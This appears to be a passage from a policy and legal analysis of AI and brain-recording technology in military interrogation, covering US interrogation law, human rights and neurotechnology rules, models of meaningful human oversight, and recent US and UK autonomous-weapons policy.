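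Another statute, from 2015, applies whether or not a test hurts. According to the text on FindLaw, nobody in US custody in an armed conflict may undergo an interrogation technique, or "any treatment related to interrogation", unless the Army Field Manual authorises and lists it. PolicyRisk's *§2000dd–2 Limitation on interrogation techniques* shows the provision still in the US Code in April 2026. The manual is the U.S. Army's *FM 2-22.3* (2006) or any similar successor. Its rules apply to every detainee, whatever their status, and troops must treat captives whose status is unclear as prisoners of war until a competent authority decides.

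Human Rights First (2015) counts 19 approaches in the manual, which work by building rapport with the detainee and offering him incentives. Recording his brain activity does neither. The statute's phrase "any treatment related to interrogation" seems broad enough to cover putting a recording cap on him, though an army lawyer might argue that the cap only aids a listed approach, such as asking direct questions. The Pentagon's 2008 directive permits credibility assessments in support of interrogation, but it can't override a statute. Brain recording would therefore need authorisation in the manual.

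The Secretary of Defense could try to add a brain test to the interrogation manual. He must review the manual every three years and publish any changes 30 days before they take effect, so he could not lawfully do so in secret. The Department of Defense has announced one such review. The reviews must also ensure that the practices in the manual do not involve "the use or threat of force". A voluntary scan might meet that condition, but a scan during which guards immobilized the prisoner could not.

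The obstacle to using a machine questioner is different. The manual defines an intelligence collector as a trained and certified person, and only such people may do the work. If a certified interrogator typed the questions for an avatar to speak, as in the Pentagon's 2025 design for vetting interviews, he could argue that the avatar was just a tool. If software chose the questions while he watched, it would be doing work that the manual reserves for him. The questions would also have to follow one of the manual's listed approaches, whether a person or software asked them.

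These limits have gaps. The 2015 statute exempts the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and other federal law enforcement, although the ban on cruel treatment still applies to them. Another provision gives US personnel a possible defence if they used officially authorised methods on suspected foreign terrorists and reasonably did not know the methods were illegal. According to Marine Corps Times' *Army interrogation manual needs revisions to prevent torture, advocates warn*, campaigners asked then Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to explicitly ban certain CIA techniques. They knew of no current abuse but feared that a future administration would find loopholes.

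### Freedom of thought, privacy and self-incrimination

Human rights law protects more than freedom from suffering, so it might cover a prisoner who never notices the sensor. The central treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, allows states to suspend some of its rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, such as a major war.

Governments can't suspend freedom of thought even in wartime, as Open Forum's *Mind wars*, by Australia's human rights commissioner Lorraine Finlay and her adviser Patrick Hooton, stresses. Privacy has weaker protection. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids only arbitrary or unlawful interference with it in ordinary times, and states may suspend it to the extent that an emergency strictly requires. The Covenant's list of rights that states can never suspend also omits an accused person's right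 not to testify against himself, although the UN committee that monitors the treaty holds that states must respect the fundamentals of a fair trial even in an emergency.

Military need therefore cannot justify recording someone's brain if doing so interferes with his freedom of thought, but if it interferes only with his privacy, a government could argue that finding a bomb was worth the intrusion. Lawyers have traditionally connected freedom of thought mostly with expression. Marcello Ienca, an ethicist at the Technical University of Munich, told Moens that the UN Secretary-General's 2026 report takes a broader view, which some activists understand to include keeping one's innermost ideas private.

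The broader view needs a limit, because interrogators have always tried to work out what prisoners are thinking. If every such inference violated an absolute right, questioning would be illegal. One possible limit is to count an inference as a violation only if the person can't keep the thought to himself. A prisoner who refuses to answer questions still can't easily stop himself from recognising a photograph. By this standard, brain tests would violate the right, as would some tests that measure sweating.

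Even if lawyers settled this question, some governments would not accept that the Covenant governs the interrogation. Zarrilli reports that the United States and Israel do not think human rights law applies in international armed conflict, especially where the laws of war already cover the matter. A prisoner held by either country would have to rely mainly on the Geneva Conventions and domestic law.

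The clearest ruling on brain tests rests on the right against self-incrimination. In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court considered polygraphs, truth drugs and a brain-wave test that police had used on suspects. It held that nobody may be forced to undergo any of them. The court reasoned that the results convey what a person knows, so compelling the test is like compelling testimony and unlike taking a fingerprint. It also found that compulsion violates personal liberty. Even the result of a voluntary test cannot itself be admitted as evidence, though courts may admit something that police discover with its help.

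The Indian court thus held that a test can compel a suspect even if he doesn't have to speak. The ruling binds Indian police and courts, but it concerned criminal investigations, and India's constitutional right against self-incrimination protects people accused of an offence. A prisoner whom soldiers question about troop positions might not qualify. The court's reasoning about personal liberty is more likely to protect him, because it doesn't depend on an accusation.

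American lawyers disagree about which part of the Constitution covers brain tests. Some apply the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves, and others apply the Fourth, which restricts searches. The choice matters because a judge can authorise a search if there is good enough reason for it, but no warrant can compel a suspect to testify against himself.

Prisoners of war generally lack these criminal-trial rights while interrogators are asking only for military information. Robin Geiß, a legal scholar whom Zarrilli cites, argues that prisoners gain these rights once the questions turn to their own possible crimes. On his view, an interrogator could ask our detainee who else uses the safe house without triggering the rights, but asking whether he built the bomb found there would trigger them. A brain recording makes this distinction harder to apply, since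 a response to a picture of the house could be used for both purposes. If prosecutors later wanted to use the recording, a court would have to decide whether he should have had a suspect's rights when soldiers made it.

### UNESCO, the United Nations and the European Union

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in Samarkand in November 2025. Lennon's *Mind over machine* describes it as non-binding guidance for national policies. The Recommendation calls for freedom of thought, meaning that people keep control over their own minds and bodies, and for laws to protect personal data. Dafna Feinholz, the UNESCO official responsible for ethics, said that "humans have to be in the loop" when discussing accountability and compensation if something goes wrong, but she did not specify which decisions a person should make.

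*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) reviews the Recommendation's more specific provisions. Under these, governments should treat data that permit inferences about mental states as sensitive, whether or not the data come from the brain, and should regulate according to risk. The provisions also address requiring people to hand over such data to get goods or services. A government could use these principles to restrict interrogation, but an army that ignored them would not be violating a treaty.

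António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, issued his report on neurotechnology in the justice system on 8 October 2026. According to Moens, it recommends that states recognise thoughts as "highly sensitive personal data" and require explicit consent before anyone uses neurotechnology in criminal justice. allAfrica reports that Claudia Fuentes Julio, who presented the report to the General Assembly, said it calls for scientific validation and bans on coercive and abusive uses. These recommendations don't bind states either. The report deals with investigations, courts and prisons, so it is relevant to a detainee who faces trial but does not directly cover a soldier whom the enemy questions for intelligence.

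The European Union's AI Act is binding, but Article 2(3) exempts AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public agency or a private contractor. The exemption removes a potentially useful protection, the Act's ban since February 2025 on AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A private employer in Europe therefore generally couldn't use a camera system to judge whether staff were anxious, but a defence ministry could use one built exclusively for vetting spies without breaking the Act. A product sold for both civilian and military use is not exempt simply because an army also buys it. Other laws, including the Convention against Torture, still apply to exempt systems.

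### Should it matter that the signal comes from the brain?

Several recent laws single out brain data. Chile's constitution directs lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and California and Colorado have added neural data to the sensitive information that their consumer-privacy laws protect. California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. These laws don't govern interrogation, but a law that did could make the same distinction, banning EEG caps but not voice analysis.

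Horiuchi thinks this line is in the wrong place. In his main example, an employer receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score might come from a headset or from the applicant's writing and old online posts, but it says the same thing about him and could cost him the same job. Horiuchi would therefore regulate both versions, using a test with three conditions:

- Technology produces the result or substantially shapes it.
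- Somebody treats the result as evidence of what a person thinks, feels, remembers or intends.
- The result can reasonably be linked to a particular person.

Under Horiuchi's test, a result does not have to be accurate to be covered. A worthless "deceptive" label from voice software is covered because an official might act on it, though he is clear that coverage does not make the label valid. The test therefore avoids a problem with the term "mental data", which can mislead people writing rules by suggesting that a decoder's output really is a piece of somebody's mind.

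Horiuchi then uses seven questions to sort the covered practices into three levels of duty and a category that is prohibited unless a narrow exception applies. The prohibited category includes cases where the inference is secret, or where refusal would have serious consequences for the person and the person has no real alternative. For the ban to apply, the inference must also concern a "core attribute" and lead to a major decision or to manipulation. Horiuchi's examples of core attributes include mental health, political commitment and intention.

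The detainee in the EEG cap would meet most of these conditions. He depends entirely on his captors, and the result could affect how long they hold him. A test of whether he intends to attack someone clearly concerns a core attribute, but it is debatable whether recognising a safe house does. If it does not, his captors would only have to meet the highest level of duty. They would have to validate the test for this use, including on people who resist it, submit it to independent review, and give a human reviewer authority to disregard the result. Many people would think a secret test of memory deserves the same ban as a secret test of intention. Horiuchi presents his categories as provisional, and this one would need work before anyone applied it to prisoners.

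He also proposes a ban on non-consensual "closed-loop" interventions, in which a system reads a person's state and uses the reading to change how that person is treated or to influence an important choice, without an independent human decision in between. The ban might cover an automated interrogator that tracked a prisoner's brain responses and selected the question most likely to make him talk.

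The main argument for special rules on brain data is that brain recording can be more invasive. An implant requires surgery, and the wearer may be unable to take it off. Neural data are also easier to define than "mental states", so officials can more easily tell what the law covers. Horiuchi accepts much of this and would add duties for implants and for devices closely tied to the body. He gives even more weight to the suggestion that the law should ban harmful acts instead of regulating data. Where lawmakers can define the act directly, he would let such a ban prevail.

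Article 17 already bans coercion whatever instrument the interrogator uses, so a rule about mental-state inference would add little protection for a prisoner forced to wear a cap. It would add more against a hidden sensor, which may not coerce anyone, and against unreliable software whose results are copied from one of a prisoner's files to another. Horiuchi would require a record of how the operators calibrated a test and whether the person cooperated, so that a later reviewer could challenge the result. If captors learned the same thing from a hidden sensor, it would violate the prisoner's privacy about as much whether it measured his brain or his pulse. The basic protection in interrogation should therefore not depend on where the signal comes from, although surgery and restraint are good reasons for stricter rules.

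### Can service members refuse?

Soldiers have more freedom than their prisoners, but less than most employees. Finlay and Hooton point out that soldiers must obey orders and that refusing a supposedly voluntary device may damage their careers. They conclude that nobody should assume a soldier's consent to brain monitoring is genuine. This is a near-term concern, because the Australian Defence Force has already run trials in which brain signals controlled robots.

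Consent is easier to protect in a research study than in daily service. A researcher can let an airman withdraw without telling his commander, and the airman can return to his normal job. If commanders later use the same headset to decide who is alert enough to fly, a pilot who refuses to wear it may stay on the ground. Horiuchi's questions about refusal are useful here: would refusing cause a substantial disadvantage because one institution controls something important, and does an equivalent alternative exist? A reaction-time test before each flight could be such an alternative for measuring fatigue, if commanders treated pilots who took the test the same as those who wore the headset.

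There may be good reasons to require some monitoring, since an exhausted pilot can kill other people and armed forces already impose medical checks that civilians could decline. But a fatigue reading might also reveal stress or other vulnerabilities that the pilot did not choose to disclose. An order to wear the headset on flying days would be easier to justify if the software discarded everything except the fatigue score and commanders could not use the data for discipline or vetting.

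Finlay and Hooton also worry that militaries will reuse technology developed for treatment or protection, including in interrogation. International law requires many states to review new weapons and methods of warfare before using them, but a headset approved as a fatigue monitor might not be reviewed again if an intelligence unit later used it for interrogation. The Australian Human Rights Commission has called for reviews throughout a device's life. These would need to cover the service member's consent, since a pilot who agreed to have her tiredness measured has not agreed to let investigators use the recordings to question her about a leak.

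## What human oversight means and how defence policy is changing it

An army that used AI to question prisoners would probably promise that a person remained in charge, but this could mean very different arrangements, some of which would do little to protect the prisoner.

### Four ways to oversee an interview

Suppose the detainee from the safe-house example sits in front of a screen while software records and scores his responses. An officer controls the questioning. He knows the case file, chooses every question, hears the answers and takes as long as he needs before the next one. He can rephrase a question, change the subject or end the session. The software may still mislead him, since he can't see how it turned a brain recording into the word "recognised".

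Now let the software write the questions and the officer approve each one. He sees the wording but not necessarily why the software chose it. He can reject a question, but how long he has depends on the pace of the session. Suppose a new question arrives every 20 seconds, and checking one properly against the file takes a minute. In four hours he would receive 720 questions and could check 240 of them. In general, if questions arrive every $\Delta$ seconds and a proper check takes $\tau$ seconds, the share he can check is

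$$\min\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

He must either slow the session down or approve most questions without much scrutiny. If his superiors judge him by how many interviews he finishes, he will probably approve them.

With a stop button, the officer watches while the software asks questions by itself. He sees and hears everything, but he can block a question only in the moment after it appears on his screen and before the avatar speaks it. If the software threatens the detainee's family, the detainee will have heard the threat before the officer can react. The button is more useful against harm that builds up slowly, such as a session that has gone on for too many hours. The officer can use it to end the session but not to correct a question.

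Finally, the officer might read a score after the session. By then he can't change the questions, though he may have days to think about the result. If he sees only "recognised, 93%", he can accept or ignore the score, but he can't tell whether an electrode slipped. With the recording, the pictures and the transcript, he could ask an expert to score the session again. He is in the loop only for later decisions, such as whether to hold the man longer. An officer with a week and a complete record might protect the detainee from wrongful detention better than one who approves a question every 20 seconds.

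To correct an error by the software, the officer needs information that reveals it, enough time to notice and respond, and the authority to change the result. Let $i$ be the probability that he has the information, $t$ the probability that he then responds in time, and $a$ the probability that he can then change the outcome. The share of errors he corrects is

$$i \times t \times a$$

If each probability is 80%, he corrects only 51% of the errors. High values for the others can't make up for a very low one. Even with full information and full authority, the officer with the stop button blocks at most 10% of bad questions if he reacts in time to only one in ten.

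Meaningful human control is control by a person with enough time, information and authority to change the outcome. Oversight is nominal when the rules give someone a role but he has so little time, information or authority that the results would be almost the same without him. An army can't tell from approval records alone whether its oversight is meaningful or nominal. If an officer approves all 720 questions the software proposes, the questions may all have been acceptable, or he may have stopped reading them. To find out, the army could plant unacceptable questions in an exercise with volunteers and count how many he rejects.

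Time pressure of this kind already exists in targeting. The Pentagon is investigating a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation which found that staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, and finished in days what had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. If they worked around the clock for four days, one team would have had less than six minutes per target, while ten teams would have had almost an hour. We therefore can't easily judge the quality of the review without knowing how many people took part. The figures also don't show that AI picked the school or that haste caused the mistake.

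### American weapons policy up to April 2026

Governments have mostly debated human control in connection with weapons. Ekelhof (2018) observed in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that most states agreed autonomous weapons need some human control, but that people used different terms for it.

The Pentagon's main policy on human oversight of autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. According to FAS, the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The current version requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, so a commander who switched on a weapon for an hour in an empty stretch of sea might meet the standard without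 approving any particular shot.

The directive is also less restrictive than people sometimes assume. When the Pentagon reissued it in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover science and technology work, Breaking Defense reported. Officials can also waive some of its requirements. Congress addressed notification of these waivers in a provision of the defence act for 2026, which AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* summarises.

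In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at, without telling the public. Bloomberg News obtained the document, which is unclassified but unreleased, and described it in a June report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter gives as reasons the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI, which "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

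The term "monitoring" is closest to on-the-loop oversight, in which an officer can stop the system, but it doesn't guarantee that power. A person who can only watch is not on the loop. Completely autonomous systems might not have even a person watching.

The same document acknowledges that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It also tells forces not to rely too much on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the laws of war whatever tools they use.

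When Bloomberg asked about the changes, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply does not strictly contradict the doctrine, since the official was describing present practice and the new chapter concerns the future. But it does not specify which decisions are critical. In the interrogation example, an army could call the decision to detain someone critical and the scoring of his brain responses routine, even though the score largely determined the decision.

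More automation does not necessarily reduce human control. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This would give reviewers information they might otherwise lack, but it would help only if they had time to investigate and the authority to remove the target from the list.

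### The June memorandum and its aftermath

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a broader policy, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and requires the AI they use to be reliable and controllable. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for using it legally.

The memorandum defines "controllability" fairly weakly, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody has to approve an action beforehand. Someone who reads a score after an interview and corrects the file could meet this definition, provided they have the means to find the error. The definition covers part of what meaningful control requires, but it does not specify how much time or information the person must have.

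The memorandum required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update. It could have revised the policy internally, and Trump ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so the public record may be incomplete.

Outside analysts disagreed about what the update should do. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in itself. Debate now tends to centre on the drone or missile that delivers the force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more limited update but agrees that confusion over what counts as an autonomous weapon is a serious problem. The CSIS proposal would cover earlier stages of the decision,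 including software choices that a person approving a strike may depend on.

Critics were more worried that the memorandum cancelled the previous presidential memorandum on AI in national security, NSM-25, and its related guidance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. Agencies must still obey statutes, which a memorandum can't repeal, but any safeguard that existed only in the cancelled guidance has lapsed unless an agency kept it in its own rules.

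The Pentagon was also in dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and supplies AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, maintained that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but it directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system US forces depend on or prevent its use. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy, subject to temporary waivers. These terms would make it harder for a supplier to enforce its own requirement for human control after delivery, although it could still decline to sell.

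On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. According to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a planning team called Project Agincourt aims to have it ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. The team's memo of 30 November calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new command of this type, but National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* argues that the president could create it under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, though its special budget and purchasing powers might need legislation. The Senate's armed services committee has proposed a similar command.

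The planned command shows that the Pentagon wants many more autonomous machines, but not how much control people will have over them. For example, an autonomous drone might fly itself but only to a target that an officer has chosen. The memo describes the command's mission as building and sustaining unmanned forces, which has no evident connection with questioning prisoners.

### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

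British policy since 2022 has called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the Financial Times that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because Britain's adversaries would not accept the same restrictions. in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports the interview and adds that Carns denied contradicting government policy. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that defence officials are considering whether to lift requirements that humans always choose targets.

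These reports confirm that the idea had support inside the British government, but not that Britain adopted it. Carns's denial is also plausible, because "context-appropriate" could allow very little involvement in some contexts. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, the campaign group Drone Wars UK called the ministry's claims about AI weapons "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana* reports that Britain had recently told a UN body that it had no autonomous weapons operating outside human oversight and no plans to develop them. A system whose distant supervisor never chose a target could still be consistent with that statement.

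British planning papers use equally ambiguous language. The UK government's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) sets out what the armed forces want from companies that might help build a network linking sensors, commanders and weapons. One of its principles is "Assume automation; prove trust". One passage says humans are to remain in the loop, "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means that the software takes the decisions and the humans in the loop only help. The wording may be a drafting mistake, since in the scenario beneath it human operators check the AI's output against the rules of engagement. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, describes another hypothetical case in which human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm a drone threat. But a company that followed the Challenge Book's wording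 literally could still claim to have kept a human in the loop.

Cole and Wilkinson (2026) wrote in October, in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, that Britain's new government had strengthened the country's ambitions for military AI. But in December its defence industry minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force. He also said, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*, that Britain had joined a consensus at the UN to prepare a new instrument on how the laws of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons. Britain had previously regarded existing law as sufficient. The states involved have not yet decided whether the instrument will be legally binding.

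Semafor reports that other NATO members are debating whether to relax similar restrictions. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends that European forces develop clear frameworks for meaningful human control when they automate parts of targeting.

American and British officials often justify looser rules by pointing to adversaries. In his memorandum, Trump accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight, but he does not name China or offer evidence, so the memorandum is a poor guide to Chinese policy. Semafor gives a more concrete example from Ukraine, where AI-guided drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts the link to their operators. Losing that link reduces the human role, whatever the policy may be.

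In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states meeting in Geneva to agree on a binding treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions, Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* reports. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argued that human judgement must stay at the centre of decisions on the use of force because machines cannot assess context as people can or answer for mistakes. Much of this reasoning would also apply to interrogating prisoners with brain-reading AI, but the proposed treaty is about weapons.

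### What these rules leave out

Directive 3000.09 covers systems that select and attack targets, not interrogation. A decoder that labels a detainee's brain responses is therefore outside its scope, even if the label harms him. The April doctrine is also about what US forces fire at, so its passage on completely autonomous systems is not evidence that the Pentagon plans to let machines question prisoners.

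Interrogation results can still influence targeting. Suppose a decoder indicates that a detainee recognised a safe house, and an analyst enters "location confirmed by detainee" in a database. Targeting software then moves the house up its list, and another officer approves a strike. People are present at every step, but the officer who could stop the strike may not know that the confirmation came from a brain test, or that the detainee might have recognised the house for an innocent reason. The CSIS proposal would bring the targeting software under weapons policy but would not cover the interview that produced the error.

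The closest thing to a requirement that a human do the questioning is the US Army interrogation manual's rule that only certified collectors may conduct interrogations. An officer who approved questions written by software would find it harder to show that he had followed this rule than one who chose the questions himself. The rule does not by itself settle who must check a machine's score of the answers.

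The June memorandum matters more for scoring and analysis, because it covers every kind of AI and applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Besides the update on weapons, Trump ordered a separate policy, due within 90 days, on how agencies govern AI in national security systems. The policy is supposed to resemble the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate, and agencies must then revise their own rules to match it. Those agency rules, some of which may be secret, are more likely than Directive 3000.09 to determine whether an analyst has to check an AI assessment of a detainee.

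The American rules discussed here would apply to different parts of the safe-house example:

| Step | Rule | Human role required |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Questioning the detainee | Army interrogation manual | A certified collector does the work |
| Scoring his responses | June 2026 memorandum | Someone can monitor the system and correct it |
| Combining the score with other intelligence | June 2026 memorandum | The same, unless agency rules add more |
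| Attacking the house with an autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate" judgement |

A detainee would struggle to use the memorandum to protect himself. Its privacy provisions refer to American citizens, and under its final section it creates no right that a person could enforce against the government. The White House left responsibility with commanders and agency heads, so a foreign prisoner whose file wrongly records a result of "recognised" would depend on them to look for the mistake, or on the separate laws against coercion and ill-treatment.

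The Pentagon can require human approval in precise terms, as it does in its guidance on AI-assisted programming, which took effect on 8 September 2026. The guidance treats code written by AI as unverified. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, and developers must record which models they used. If AI rewrote a safety-critical part of an interviewing program, the guidance would require a person to approve the new code but not the questions the program then asked.

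## Arguments for a smaller human role

Most of the arguments for a smaller human role come from satellite intelligence, targeting, staff vetting and policing. An argument that works in one of these fields may fail when applied to interrogating a prisoner.

### Speed and volume

In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said that his agency's data was becoming so enormous that people had to accept some help from AI. The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine and Britain's armed forces minister add that rivals will not wait. Together, these claims make a fairly strong argument:

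1. Sensors collect intelligence faster than people can read it.
2. Intelligence that nobody reads in time is useless, however good the reader's judgement.
3. Software can read it as fast as it arrives.
4. Rivals will use such software without having a person check each result.
5. An army that insists on checking will therefore learn of some threats too late.
6. So software should act on some intelligence without a person's approval.

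The first premise is plausible for satellite imagery. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth claims that NGA has more data than any other US intelligence agency. Via Satellite's *NGA Embraces AI to Help Manage Increase in Data* reports that he expects the amount arriving from space to rise steeply over the next eight years. NGA already circulates some intelligence that no person has handled, under the label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label indicates whether software analysed the image or only distributed the product.

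But Whitworth thinks a person may still need to double-check the software's work in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. If software first discards most of the material, people may have time to judge the rest. The amount of material alone is therefore a weak reason for people to give up the final decision. The need for speed is a better reason when a decision can't wait for a check, as with an incoming missile.

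Interrogation rarely has this problem. A prisoner reveals information no faster than he talks, and an interrogator in the room hears all of it. Some information expires quickly, such as the location of an ambush planned for tonight. Even then, spending a minute checking an important question uses little of the time left.

A shortage of interrogators is a better reason for automation. Suppose the camp with 1,000 detainees has ten interrogators, who can each complete two four-hour interviews a day. Interviewing everyone would take 50 days. Software that questioned 100 detainees at a time, day and night, would finish in 40 hours. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), published by the American think tank SCSP, makes a similar argument about recruiting spies. It envisages AI managing hundreds of conversations with potential sources at once, which would free human officers for nuanced judgements and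 high-stakes operations.

Brain recording would be harder to scale up than conversation, because every detainee would need a cap and somebody to keep the electrodes in place. The results would also create work, since the ten interrogators would need about six days to interview the 116 detainees flagged by the hypothetical test for knowledge of a weapons cache. Screening could still reduce the work from 50 days to about a week, though with the misses and false alarms described earlier. The army could limit the harm from these errors by using the results only to decide whom to interview first. An interrogator would then still judge each detainee, so the most important part of the human role would not shrink.

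Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, a legal analysis of weapons controlled through brain–computer interfaces, raises two objections to the premise about rivals. First, if the law bans a fast weapon for everyone, neither side gains from its speed. Second, an army can't justify a weapon by the pace of combat that its own use of the weapon created. The first objection holds only if the enemy obeys the ban, which advocates of looser rules doubt. The second doesn't apply to an army whose enemy used the weapon first.

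Both problems matter less in interrogation, because armies do not compete directly when they question prisoners. If one army questions captured soldiers faster, it may learn the other's plans sooner. The other army can respond by changing its plans, but it gains little by rushing its own interrogations.

Software could save more time before and after an interview than during it. *HUMINT*, a report on technology for human intelligence, considers AI useful for transcription, searching across languages and matching names to people, but not yet for judging who is lying. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, reports that the newest AI is already changing how intelligence officers work with human sources. An interrogator who gets a translated transcript within minutes can prepare a better second interview and still make every decision.

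### Consistency

DCSA, the Pentagon's vetting agency, wanted its AI voice agent to reduce interviewers' gender and cultural biases. The reasoning is presumably this:

1. Two interviewers may judge the same applicant differently.
2. Part of the difference comes from prejudice about the applicant's gender or culture.
3. Software can ask every applicant the same questions in the same words and tone.
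4. Prejudice then has fewer chances to affect the result.
5. Software should therefore ask the questions.

The third premise is roughly true of the scripted avatar that the Army trainees met. It is less true of a language model that writes its own follow-up questions, since the model may treat two applicants differently for reasons nobody can see. A human interviewer can also read from a fixed list. The avatar would then keep only its advantage in tone and expression, which has some value because a person can sneer while reading a fixed question.

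The fourth premise is more doubtful, since software can be consistent and still unfair. Suppose an agency has 100 interviewers. Twenty of them mark honest foreign-born applicants as evasive 15 percentage points more often than other honest applicants, while the other 80 treat both groups alike. If the agency assigns interviewers at random, honest foreign-born applicants will be marked as evasive three points more often on average. Software that learned from all the interviewers' verdicts might apply that three-point difference in every interview. An applicant's result would no longer depend on which interviewer he got, but the gap between the groups would be just as large.

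Supporters can reply that bias is easier to find and correct in software. A tester can give a program the same answers twice and change only the speaker's accent, whereas a human interviewer would notice the repetition. Correcting the program would then improve every later interview. This is the best reason to think software might become fairer than people, but it applies only if someone runs these tests.

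In its statement to Defense News, DCSA gave no figures on whether the voice agent reduces bias. To find out, researchers could randomly assign honest volunteers from different groups to a human or a software interviewer and compare how often each interviewer wrongly flagged people in each group. If the software wrongly flagged 10% of honest people in one group and 15% in another, researchers would need about 690 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Army's avatar experiment was far smaller and did not test whether the avatar treated groups equally.

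Consistency is also less useful in interrogation than in vetting. A vetting agency wants the same facts about everyone, such as debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Prisoners know different things, so a list of questions that suits a captured radio operator would waste most of a cook's interview. Prisoners who have already heard the questions can warn the others what to expect.

### Humane treatment

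The most attractive argument is that machines might spare prisoners from abuse. Medical Xpress' *High-tech interrogations may promote abuse* (2008), a press release from Penn State, reports that some commentators thought fMRI could make torture obsolete. Combined with the observation that software has no temper to lose, the argument is as follows:

1. Some interrogators hurt prisoners out of anger, and others because they believe pain will make them talk.
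2. Software doesn't get angry.
3. A brain recording could reveal what a prisoner knows without causing pain.
4. An interrogator who can get information painlessly has no reason to hurt anyone.
5. Replacing part of the interrogator's work with software and brain recording would therefore reduce abuse.

The second premise is true, but abuse can result from policy as well as from an outburst. According to the Penn State release, military psychologists advised interrogators after the September 11 attacks on how to increase stress and exploit detainees' fears. An army could give software the same instructions. Amanda McAllister Novak, a privacy lawyer, told Defense News that the belief in excessive force might lead some contractors to set voice software performance targets that permit bullying. The software also doesn't need sleep, so a session could continue long after a human interrogator would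 have stopped.

A person with a stop button might prevent verbal torture by the software, but Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, pointed out that the person might approve of it. The best reply is that software can record every word it speaks, whereas a human abuser may leave no record. The recording would deter abuse only if someone outside the interrogation unit could examine it and punish those responsible.

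The third premise depends on the accuracy of brain reading, which is poor for detecting lies and limited for detecting recognition. The fourth conflicts with Jonathan Marks's worry, discussed earlier, that when a brain test flagged someone, interrogators would treat that person more harshly to get the details.

Marks feared that fMRI "might become a license for further abuse". He thought colourful brain images would persuade interrogators that they were facing a terrorist. His own scan might have misled them, because he had lived in London during the IRA's bombing campaigns and expected his brain to "light up" at the word Semtex, a plastic explosive.

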